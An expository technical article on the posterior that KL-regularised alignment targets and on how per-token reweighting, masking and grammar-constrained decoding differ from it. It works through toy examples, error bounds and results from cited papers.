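# Token-by-token reward reweighting and the posterior it approximates

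## What distribution does alignment aim at?

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Aligning it means shifting that distribution towards responses people want, such as helpful, truthful or inoffensive ones, while keeping the fluency and knowledge it gained from its training data. Engineers can either train the model further, usually by reinforcement learning against a score for good responses, or leave the model unchanged and alter how they draw text from it. A popular version of the second approach, which takes little compute, multiplies the probability of each candidate next token by a score, renormalises, picks a token, and repeats until the response ends.

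In their standard form, both approaches have the same target, a distribution over whole responses that has the form of a Bayesian posterior. Token-by-token reweighting generally produces a different distribution, and measuring the difference requires an exact description of the target.

### Responses and their scores

Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are autoregressive, which means, as Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains, that training teaches them to predict each token from the tokens before it. The predictions multiply. Write y for a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, the last of which marks the end, and p0 for the base model, the model before anyone applies a reward or a constraint. Then

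p0(y) = p0(y₁) × p0(y₂ | y₁) × … × p0(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The notation omits the prompt, although every factor also depends on it. If the successive tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A reward r(y) is a number assigned to a finished response y. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In both cases the reward applies only to complete text, so half a proof has no reward yet. This causes most of the difficulty of steering a model token by token.

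### Two ways to measure distance

The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is the average, over responses drawn from q, of the log of the ratio between them:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ).

Suppose there are only two possible responses, and q gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while p gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37, while KL(p ‖ q) ≈ 0.51, so the order matters. If q puts any probability on a response that p rules out, KL(q ‖ p) is infinite, even though KL(p ‖ q) may be finite.

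Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example it is 0.4, and it cannot exceed 1. By Pinsker's inequality, twice the square of the TV is at most the KL (here 0.32 against 0.37). A small KL therefore guarantees a small TV, but the KL can be infinite even when the TV is small.

### The objective and its optimum

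Maximising expected reward and nothing else gives a bad result even when the reward is perfect. The best policy (the reinforcement-learning word for the distribution under adjustment) puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response and never produces anything else. The usual remedy charges the policy for moving away from the base model:

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p0).

The coefficient β is the price of distance. A large β keeps q near the base model, and a small β means strong steering. Finding the best q takes three lines:

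J(q) = Σ q(y) [ r(y) − β log( q(y) / p0(y) ) ]

= −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / ( p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

= β log Z − β KL(q ‖ σ),

where

σ(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and Z = Σ p0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The second line writes r as β log exp(r/β) and moves it inside the logarithm. The third divides the weights p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) by their sum Z, the partition function, to give the distribution σ. Now q appears only in the KL term, which is zero when q equals σ and positive otherwise. So σ is the unique optimum, where the objective equals β log Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) gives essentially this proof, but its β is the inverse of the one here.

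The same line yields the regret of any other policy, meaning how far it falls short of the best:

J(σ) − J(q) = β KL(q ‖ σ).

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to turn an optimisation problem into a sampling problem. The closer a method's output distribution is to σ, the higher the method scores on J.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a toy case of five possible responses. Their base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and a verifier accepts the first three. With β = 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, so each accepted response gets nine times its base weight before renormalising. The normalising constant Z is 5, and the resulting distribution σ is (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05). Four policies compare as follows.

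| Policy | Expected reward | KL to base model | J | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Target σ | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Base model restricted to accepted responses | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Always the first response | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.05 | 0.78 |

The last policy never makes a mistake, but it scores worse than the base model because the objective heavily penalizes dropping the other two good answers.

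### The posterior reading

The formula for σ multiplies p0 by exp(r/β) and renormalises, the same way Bayes' rule combines a prior with the likelihood of some evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets σ as a posterior, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Their appendix defines the missing event as O = 1, where O is a yes-or-no variable for "optimality", and sets the probability that O = 1 given y to exp(r(y)), taking β as 1. This only works if r is never positive, since a probability cannot exceed one. Any reward with an upper bound can meet this condition, because subtracting the bound from r multiplies every weight and Z by the same constant and leaves σ unchanged. For example, if r(y) is the log probability that a reader finds y inoffensive, then σ is the distribution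 of base-model texts given that the reader finds them inoffensive, and Z is the probability that the reader finds a random base-model text inoffensive.

The link to training comes from a bound. For any q, Jensen's inequality gives

log P(O = 1) = log Σ p0(y) exp(r(y)) ≥ E_q[r(y)] − KL(q ‖ p0),

and the right-hand side is J with β = 1. Statisticians call this the evidence lower bound. Pushing it up by adjusting the parameters of q is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that nobody can compute directly. KL-regularised reinforcement learning is therefore variational inference in which the parameters are a network's weights.

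Korbak and his co-authors argue that the Bayesian interpretation is more than a change of vocabulary, because the KL term seems to make the method succeed. Reward maximisation degenerates without it, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL in the opposite direction and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, obtains comparable results. A sceptic can reply that nobody observes O, and that the "evidence" is a score someone chose and exponentiated. That seems fair, and the three-line derivation holds without the Bayesian interpretation. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

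Reading alignment's target as a posterior separates choosing the target from approximating it, and adds a second family of methods for the approximation. Variational inference trains a new model, while Monte Carlo methods draw samples and correct them, leaving the base model unchanged. Outsiders often can't train a model that they can reach only through an API. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limitation, treating the closed model as a fixed prior over an agent's whole course of action and sampling from the posterior.

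Training also has an approximation problem. A network can only represent some distributions, and σ may not be among them. Dymetman gives an example with three-token sequences over a three-token vocabulary, a verifier that accepts a sequence when its first and last tokens match, and a policy that sees only the previous token. At β = 0.1, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. Under still stronger steering, its TV from the base model restricted to valid sequences settles near 0.67, although another policy in the same class gets to about 0.37. A real language model is much more flexible than this policy, and Dymetman offers the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a trained model has reached σ.

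### Weak steering, strong steering and hard constraints

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and σ approaches the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, σ concentrates on the response with the highest reward or, if several tie, spreads over them in proportion to their base probabilities. In the five-response example, this limit is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), the third row of the table.

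Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it shrink towards zero. Without the KL term, every policy that produces only accepted responses gets the maximum score of 1, and the objective does not favour a diverse policy over a repetitive one. Some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, but the objective then no longer specifies a single target distribution.

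A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing how often the base model succeeds. For a 0-or-1 reward, Dymetman calculates the β that makes 90% of the draws from σ valid. It is about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time, and infinite if it already succeeds 90% of the time, since no steering is needed.

Small β also changes which errors the objective penalizes. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-response case. The first is at a TV distance of only 0.07 from the ideal limit, but 7% of its output is invalid. The second puts 88% of its probability on one response and is at a TV distance of 0.54, but only 2% of its output is invalid. When β is below roughly 0.06, the second policy scores higher on J. Low regret at small β is therefore mostly evidence that a policy avoids bad responses, and much weaker evidence that it keeps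 the variety of the good ones.

Aiming at σ also magnifies mistakes in r. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a judge that overrates a rare set of bad responses. If the base model produces these responses 1% of the time and the judge scores them one point above the good ones, the bad responses make up 60% of σ at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Whether σ is the right target depends on the reward, and is a separate question from how to approximate σ.

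Some requirements are absolute: a chatbot must never curse, or a program must compile. For these it helps to write the target with a general non-negative score φ, the potential, in place of exp(r/β):

σ(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(y) φ(y).

Let φ be 1 when a response meets the constraint and 0 when it breaks it. Then Z is the probability that a response from the base model meets the constraint, and σ is the base model conditioned on meeting it, so forbidden responses get probability zero and the rest keep their relative odds. σ is the closest distribution to the base model in KL among those that never break the constraint, at a distance of −log Z. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) frames mathematical reasoning in the same way, with φ equal to 1 for a response that solves the problem and 0 otherwise.

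### Why not sample whole responses?

The base model's probabilities and the potential are enough to compute how much more likely one response is than another under σ, because Z cancels from the ratio. Drawing samples from σ is harder. Z is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens each, too many for any computer to enumerate.

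Rejection sampling avoids the sum. It draws a complete response from the base model, accepts it with probability φ(y) divided by the largest value φ can take, and otherwise discards it and tries again. Accepted responses follow σ exactly. For a hard constraint, this means generating responses until one passes. The average number of attempts per accepted response is the largest φ divided by Z, which equals the largest ratio σ(y)/p0(y) over all responses. If one response in a thousand passes, each accepted sample takes a thousand attempts on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, this average can never exceed exp(1/β), but at β = 0.1 that limit is about 22,000.

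Length makes this much worse. Rohatgi and colleagues use a base model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, under a ban on c. A string of 100 letters passes with probability (2/3)^100, so rejection sampling needs around 4 × 10^17 attempts. Yet someone who simply picked a or b at random, a hundred times over, would produce an exact sample at once. (That shortcut is exact here because each letter is independent of the others, which is not how language works.)

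Best-of-N, the more common recipe, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The amount of compute is fixed in advance, but the output distribution is not σ. With a 0-or-1 reward, the chance that at least one of the N passes is 1 − (1 − Z)^N, so when one response in a thousand is good, the chance is less than 10% for N = 100 and about 63% for N = 1,000. With graded rewards, raising N pushes the output towards the highest score regardless of β. Soft best-of-N, a variant that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses alongside the plain version, picks among the N at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). This is a form of importance sampling, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) points out, and its output distribution approaches σ as N grows, but it still cannot choose a good response that is not among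 the N.

A better way of handling whole responses would not solve this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that can only sample from the base model and score finished responses needs, in the worst case, a number of scores proportional to the largest ratio σ(y)/p0(y), even to get within a total variation distance of 1/4 of σ. The proof hides a small random set of rewarded responses among the rest. Until the method samples one of them, it cannot distinguish this case from one in which no response is rewarded, so it cannot determine which distribution to produce.

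The solution is to use information before the response is finished. In the three-letter example, the largest ratio for a whole string is extremely large, but the ratio for any single letter is only 1.5. The base model already generates one token at a time, and σ, like any distribution over sequences, also has next-token probabilities. The remaining problem is how a sampler can find these probabilities, or approximate them closely enough, when the reward is known only at the end.

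## What does per-token reweighting leave out?

Given σ's next-token probabilities, a sampler could generate an exact draw from σ one token at a time without discarding anything. These probabilities have a simple formula, but most token-by-token methods leave out one of its factors.

### The exact next-token rule

Write s for a prefix, meaning the part of a response written so far, and sv for the same prefix with the token v added. The look-ahead value of s is the expected potential of the finished response when the base model completes it:

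ψ*(s) = Σ p0(rest | s) φ(s followed by rest),

where the sum runs over every way of finishing. For a hard constraint, ψ*(s) is the probability that the base model, continuing from s, ends up with a valid response. For the empty prefix ψ* equals Z, and for a finished response it equals φ.

Under σ, the probability that a response begins with s is the sum of p0(y)φ(y)/Z over all responses y that begin that way. Every term contains the factor p0(s), and taking it outside the sum leaves

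σ(s) = p0(s) ψ*(s) / Z.

Dividing the same expression for sv by this one gives the next-token probability:

σ(v | s) = p0(v | s) × ψ*(sv) / ψ*(s).

So the exact rule is itself a per-token reweighting, with each token weighted by the average final score the base model would get after choosing it. If a token has half the base probability of another but three times the chance of leading to a good completion, σ gives it the higher probability. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls the target "non-causal" because the right distribution for the first token depends on a score known only after the last.

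### A recursion for the look-ahead value

The look-ahead value of a prefix is the average of the look-ahead values one token later:

ψ*(s) = Σ_v p0(v | s) ψ*(sv).

The probabilities in the exact rule therefore already add up to one. We can also use the recursion to compute ψ*, starting from finished responses, where it equals φ, and working backwards. This is feasible only for toy problems, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion two-token prefixes. Zhao and colleagues instead train a network to estimate ψ*.

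Reinforcement learning usually works with the logarithm. Put φ = exp(r/β) and define V(s) = β log ψ*(s). Then V equals the reward r on a finished response, and the recursion becomes

V(s) = β log Σ_v p0(v | s) exp( V(sv)/β ).

This is a soft Bellman equation. When the next position depends only on the chosen token, the ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a position to the highest value reachable in one step. The soft version replaces that maximum with a smooth average. As β shrinks, V(s) approaches the highest reward the base model can reach from s, and as β grows, it approaches its average reward from s. The exact rule multiplies p0(v | s) by exp((V(sv) − V(s))/β). The blog post *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* derives V(s) as the best score any policy can get from s onwards on the KL-penalised objective, which agrees with the optimum of β log Z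 for a whole response.

V can differ a great deal from the expected reward. For example, if β = 0.1 and the base model, continuing from some prefix, earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the prefix's expected reward is 0.01 but its V is about 0.54. This is slightly higher than the V of a prefix that guarantees a reward of 0.5. Preferring the riskier prefix makes sense because a sampler that follows σ keeps steering towards the good ending, whereas the expected reward is calculated as if steering stopped at the prefix.

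Probability theorists call the exact rule a Doob h-transform. It conditions a random process on a future event by weighting each step with a function h, here ψ*. The average of h after the next step equals its present value (the martingale condition). Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove the rule in this form for text that must obey a grammar in *Attention Meets Reachability*, and call h the survival probability.

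### What a myopic sampler draws

Suppose the potential is a product of scores, one for each step, and that the score for step t depends only on the first t tokens:

φ(y) = φ_1(y₁) × φ_2(y₁y₂) × … × φ_T(y).

A ban on certain words has this form, with φ_t equal to 0 if a banned word appears at step t and 1 otherwise. The myopic sampler multiplies each next-token probability by the score for that step and renormalises:

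q(v | s) = p0(v | s) φ_t(sv) / Z_t(s), with Z_t(s) = Σ_v p0(v | s) φ_t(sv).

To get the probability of a whole response, multiply these factors together. The numerators combine into p0(y)φ(y), so

q(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / ( Z_1 × Z_2(y₁) × … × Z_T(y₁…y_{T−1}) ).

The target has the same numerator, divided by Z. Therefore

σ(y) / q(y) = ( Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T ) / Z.

The product of local normalisers usually varies between responses, because each Z_t depends on the prefix. If it were the same for every response, it would have to equal Z and the sampler would be exact. Under a mask, which zeroes the probability of forbidden tokens, Z_t(s) is the share of next-token probability that remains. Suppose that after some prefix the base model gives 99% of its probability to forbidden tokens. Then Z_t is 0.01, and renormalising makes each surviving token a hundred times as likely. Nothing lowers the probability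 of the earlier tokens that led to this prefix, so the sampler draws such responses too often. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) explains that conditioning on the constraint raises the weight of early tokens that make the constraint easier to satisfy later. In an example from the same paper, a masked model gets stuck after writing "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg..."

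Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use the product of normalisers as a correction weight. It costs almost nothing, because the sampler computes every Z_t anyway. The same quantities give the size of the error:

KL(q ‖ σ) = log Z − E_q[ log Z_1 + … + log Z_T ].

For a soft reward, β times this is the regret on the objective J.

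φ can be split into step scores in many ways, and the choice changes q but not σ. At one extreme, every score except the last is 1, so the sampler follows the base model until the final token, when it may be too late to fix the response. At the other extreme, the score for each step is ψ*(sv)/ψ*(s). Every local normaliser is then 1 and q equals σ, which is why Loula and colleagues describe local decoding as exact when its intermediate scores are expected future potentials. Practical methods fall in between. Some also use step scores whose product is not φ, and σ/q then contains a second error factor, φ(y) divided by the product of the scores.

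### Strings with exactly one 1

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. The base model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. Three strings qualify, and the target distribution gives each a probability of 1/3.

A mask allows any digit that can still lead to a valid string. It allows both digits at the first step, so the sampler starts with 1 half the time, and the only valid string from there is 100. If the sampler starts with 0, the mask allows both digits again, so 010 and 001 each get a quarter of the total probability.

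| String | Target σ | Masking q | Product of local normalisers | σ/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/3 |

The last column is the fourth divided by Z = 3/8, as the formula requires. The total variation between σ and q is 1/6, and KL(σ ‖ q) is about 0.08 bits. All of the error comes from the first digit. The base model completes a valid string with probability 1/4 after a 1 and 1/2 after a 0. The exact rule uses these probabilities and starts with 1 a third of the time, while the mask uses only the fact that a valid completion is possible after either digit.

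The error is small here, but it grows with length. With ten digits, each valid string should have probability 1/10, but masking still puts the 1 first half the time, second a quarter of the time, and so on. The total variation rises to 0.575, and with a hundred digits it reaches about 0.92. At that length, KL(σ ‖ q) is roughly 44 bits, because masking almost never produces the strings whose 1 comes late, while KL(q ‖ σ) is under 5 bits. Every string the sampler produces satisfies the constraint, so a test that checks only validity would not detect the error at any length.

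The sampler is biased because it cannot account for the probability of each prefix's valid completions. Dang and colleagues say that it cannot count those completions, which is accurate for a uniform base model but not in general. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only permitted outputs are "a" and "ba", so each first letter has exactly one valid completion. The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1, and after "b" it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01. Masking allows both first letters, so it produces "ba" 40% of the time, while the posterior probability of "ba" is 0.004/0.064, or 6.25%.

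### The same bias in ordinary language

Combining two prompts creates a softer version of the problem. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", looking for people who fit both. Here p0 is the model with the first prompt, and φ is the probability of the whole completion under the second. Because φ is a product of next-token probabilities, a myopic sampler can multiply the two next-token distributions at each step and renormalise.

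They generated 200 completions by beam search, which keeps several high-scoring partial texts at a time, and computed the probability of each one under the local and the global product. The local product gave relatively too much weight to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." As a check, they scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The global probabilities correlated with these scores at 0.958, and the local ones at 0.090, indistinguishable from zero. The test covered only one pair of prompts on an old model, and the beam search used the local product to choose the 200 completions, so the results illustrate the effect but don't establish how common it is.

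Chan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to generic early tokens such as "a" and "my", which are fairly probable under both prompts. The local normaliser Z_t may explain how this happens. It is the sum over tokens of the probability under one prompt times the probability under the other. If both prompts put all their probability on the same next token, Z_t is 1. If both spread it evenly over the same hundred tokens, Z_t is 0.01, even though the prompts agree perfectly. A vague opening such as "a great" leaves many continuations open, so the two prompts will rarely produce the same one. This lowers the completion's score under the global product, but local renormalisation cancels the reduction by dividing by Z_t at every step. The reduction to cancel was presumably smaller after "Carl".

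The bias can even reverse an ordering. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, study two standard ways of cutting off unlikely tokens: top-k, which keeps the k most probable ones at each step, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. They construct a four-letter model for which the string "ab" is more probable than "ba", yet top-k sampling with k = 2 draws "ba" more often. They also prove that for some models the KL between the locally and the globally normalised distribution, in either direction, grows at least in proportion to the maximum length. (In their experiments the locally normalised text usually resembled human writing more, but the global target there was a truncated base model, with no reward in it.)

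### When the local rule is exact

The myopic sampler weights a candidate token v by its score at the current step. The exact rule multiplies that score by the expected product of all later scores, given that the response continues from sv. If this expected product is the same for every candidate, it cancels and the two rules agree. Under a hard constraint, every allowed token has a score of 1, and the expected product is the survival probability ψ*(sv). Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is exact at a prefix s if and only if ψ*(sv) is the same for every allowed token. In the three-digit example, the survival probabilities are equal after a first 0, which is why 010 and 001 come out in the right proportion to each other.

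The condition holds when tokens are independent, the length is fixed, and the reward is additive, meaning a sum of separate rewards for each token. The sampler's current choice then doesn't affect the distribution of later tokens, so it doesn't affect their expected score either. This is why choosing a or b at random gave exact samples of strings without the letter c.

Even when the reward is a sum of per-token terms, per-token reweighting can differ from the posterior if the tokens aren't independent. Suppose a response has two words, the first is A or B with equal probability, and the only rule is that the second word must not be an insult. The base model follows A with an insult 10% of the time and B with one 50% of the time. Masking insults token by token doesn't change the first word, so A still has a probability of 50%. Under the posterior, its probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about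 64%. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses scores of this kind, products of one weight per token, and still has to sum over possible future tokens. To make the sum manageable, it replaces the language model, for this calculation only, with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model in which one hidden state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to the future.

A sampler that weights the final token by the true potential φ makes no error at that step, because the response is then complete and there are no future tokens to average over, but it may already have made the important errors at earlier tokens.

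Language models rarely meet these conditions exactly, so it helps to know how large the error is when they come close. For a hard constraint, let Γ be the largest survival probability among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest. Alpay and Senturk show that at a single step KL(q ‖ σ) is at most log Γ and the total variation is at most √(½ log Γ). The second bound is loose. For the first of ten binary digits, Γ is 9 and the bound is 1.05, although total variation can't exceed 1 and its true value here is 0.4. Maximising the total variation directly for a given Γ gives (√Γ − 1)/(√Γ + 1), which is 0.5 in this case. The KL for the whole response is the sum of the KLs at each step, averaged over the prefixes that the sampler visits.

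Local normalisers provide another guarantee, which does not require survival probabilities. If a mask always keeps at least 99.9% of the next-token probability, then over 100 tokens the product of normalisers lies between 0.905 and 1, and so does Z. The total variation distance from the posterior is therefore below 0.1. Gareev and colleagues similarly bound the KL for top-p by T log(1/p), since each normaliser is at least p. With p = 0.9 and 100 tokens, this bound exceeds 10 nats, so the guarantee is useful only when the constraint hardly ever interferes.

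### Three meanings of "greedy"

Writers on decoding use the word "greedy" for three separate properties, and a method can have one without the others.

Greedy decoding usually means taking the most probable token at every step. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes it as the limiting case of a next-token distribution with all its mass on one token. In this sense, "greedy" refers to how the decoder picks from a distribution, whatever that distribution is.

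In work on constraints, "greedy" usually means myopic. Dang and colleagues call masking "greedy and myopic" even though the masked sampler draws its tokens at random. Neither always picking the most probable token nor adding randomness would make such a method less myopic.

Finally, a decoder may score a prefix as if it were a finished response, for example by giving half an answer to a reward model trained on whole ones. This replaces the exact rule's ψ*(s) with φ(s), and the result can be worse than that of a mask. Suppose the test "exactly one 1" is applied to the prefixes of a three-digit binary string. The prefix 1 passes and the prefix 0 fails, although 0 is the better start, so a sampler that weights tokens by this test always writes 100.

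A decoder still needs to sample even if it knows ψ* exactly. Suppose it instead chose the token with the highest ψ* at each step. In the three-digit example, it would start with 0, because 1/2 is more than 1/4, and would never produce 100. The second digit is a tie. Breaking the tie at random gives a total variation distance of 1/3 from the target, twice that of plain masking, and always breaking it the same way gives 2/3. In a real language model, ignoring p0 would also be a problem, because the decoder would choose a token that the base model writes once in a million times over every ordinary word if it made success slightly more likely. Multiplying ψ* by p0 before taking the maximum would fix this, but the decoder would still give one response where the posterior has many.

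## How far does token masking distort a hard constraint?

Programs that read a language model's output usually need an exact format, such as JSON, an SQL query, or code that compiles. The standard way to get it is grammar-constrained decoding, which masks every token that cannot lead to a valid string and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. The method is in everyday commercial use, and the systems Dang and colleagues list include OpenAI's API and the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar.

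### From a grammar to a mask

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings, and the rules may refer to themselves. For example, a JSON value can be a list of JSON values. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes how a tool turns such a grammar into a mask. A lexer groups characters into terminals, which are the grammar's units, such as numbers, names or brackets. A parser then checks the order of the terminals, using a stack to track what is still open.

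Enforcing a grammar is difficult mainly because a language model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's terminals. One token may contain half a name, or a bracket and the start of the next word. The 2025 tool therefore works out in advance which terminals each token could produce from each lexer state, and during generation it looks up which of these the parser can accept. Older tools needed either more than a second per token or more than half an hour to prepare a grammar. The 2025 tool prepares grammars about 18 times faster and takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) generates Java, Go, Python and JSON at close to unconstrained speed.

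Masking guarantees a valid response only if the response finishes. A sampler can keep opening JSON braces, each of them legal, until it reaches its length limit. In a function-calling test by Dang and colleagues with a 128-token limit, almost 5% of the JSON outputs from a masking-based sampler were invalid.

Masking also gives no guarantee about the distribution over valid responses. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of strings give the same mask after every prefix, so rewriting the grammar can make the tool faster but doesn't change the bias.

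### Grammar-aligned decoding

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the problem its usual formulation, in which outputs should always obey the grammar and otherwise follow the model's own distribution. This is the target σ with a potential of 1 for grammatical outputs and 0 for all others. The paper points out that masking can produce text that is grammatical but unlikely under the model, and therefore often poor.

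One test case used in multiple papers allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the base model picks each digit with equal probability, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

The exact correction needs the look-ahead value ψ*, which Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality. Their algorithm, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), estimates it from past samples. It starts by assuming that every prefix will lead to a grammatical string, so it draws the first sample just as ordinary masking would. Whenever the mask removes a token, ASAp subtracts that token's probability from the estimates for all the prefixes leading to it.

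In the five-digit example, suppose the first sample is 00000. ASAp uses this sample to lower its estimate for the prefix 0 from 1 to 1/16, because the first 0 must be followed by four more 0s. The estimate for the prefix 1 is still 1, so the next sample starts with 0 with probability (1/16)/(1 + 1/16) = 1/17, which is correct.

The estimates approach the true values from above, but only along paths that ASAp has already sampled. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares ASAp to sampling without replacement. ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length, it is about as slow as rejection sampling.

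The evidence on ASAp's accuracy is mixed. Park and colleagues found that ASAp's outputs often had higher probability under the model than outputs from masking. Two later comparisons favoured masking. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ASAp 100 samples per grammar, and it was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of 14 grammars. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) drew 2,000 samples for most problems and found ASAp slightly worse than masking on average. ASAp is exact in the limit of many samples, which is of little use to someone who needs one good output now.

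### The error at a single step

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis of the bias. It studies masking combined with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Speculative decoding speeds up generation while preserving the large model's distribution, but when a mask is applied, it preserves the masked distribution instead. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples matched the masked distribution to within a total variation distance of 0.007, so speculative decoding leaves the bias unchanged.

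Let m(s) be the average look-ahead value over the tokens that the masked sampler might choose after the prefix s:

m(s) = Σ_v q(v | s) ψ*(sv).

Dividing the exact next-token rule by the masked one gives

σ(v | s) / q(v | s) = ψ*(sv) / m(s).

A token that is twice as likely as average to end well should therefore have twice its masked probability. Taking logs and averaging over σ gives the KL identity of Nie and colleagues:

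KL(σ ‖ q) at s = Σ_v σ(v | s) log( ψ*(sv) / m(s) ).

In the five-digit example, the look-ahead values after the first digit are 1/16 and 1, which average 17/32. The correct probability of starting with 0 is 2/17 of the probability under masking, and the KL divergence is about 0.47 nats.

A practical sampler has only estimates of ψ*. If each estimate is within δ of the true value, and δ is smaller than m(s), then the TV from the exact rule at that step is at most

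δ / (m(s) − δ).

To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, δ can be at most one eleventh of m(s). If half of the continuations satisfy the constraint, an error of 0.045 is acceptable. If only one in ten million does, the error can be at most about 10⁻⁸. A second bound, based on relative error, does not depend on m(s). If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, the TV is at most ε/(1 − ε). But the low-compute estimators that Nie and colleagues tested do not guarantee a small relative error, and they are least reliable for tokens that lead to dead ends.

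Computing ψ* exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and its hardest problems are believed to be harder than those in NP. The proof uses a base model that picks every letter with equal probability. The look-ahead value of a first letter is then the number of grammatical strings of length n that start with it, divided by the number of ways to fill the remaining n − 1 places. If we could compute look-ahead values quickly, we could therefore also quickly count the strings of length n in any grammar, which is a #P-complete problem.

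This result relies on ambiguous grammars, in which one string can have several parses, so it does not explain why JSON is difficult. For an unambiguous grammar like JSON's and a model this simple, a computer can count the parses efficiently. Exact calculation is hard for JSON because the language model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix. Two prefixes that leave the parser in the same state can still have different look-ahead values, so the calculation has to run the model on every valid prefix.

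When the model is also simple, the exact correction can take very little compute even if the bias is large. Nie and colleagues consider strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, under a base model that writes a 1 with probability 0.7. There are 614 million valid strings, but the look-ahead value depends only on the position and the number of ones so far. Computing it for all 496 states takes less than a millisecond. Masking has a TV of 0.909 from the target, because 70% of its strings start with a 1, instead of the correct 48%. Its strings tend to reach 15 ones too early, and the remaining digits must then be zeros.

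### Brackets and JSON on a real model

Nie and colleagues' main figure for a real language model, the open 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, is a TV of 0.996. The valid outputs are the 988 strings of balanced brackets with at most 16 characters and at most three levels of nesting. An exact calculation with a prompt asking for brackets gave a larger TV, 0.99995.

Without a mask, Qwen3-8B produces a valid string less than once in a million attempts, and in the exact calculation nearly all of that probability belongs to the empty string. A sample from the posterior is therefore almost always empty, whereas the masked sampler writes brackets. A user who had asked for brackets would presumably prefer the masked output. The example shows that the two distributions can be almost completely different, but it is poor evidence that masking does harm.

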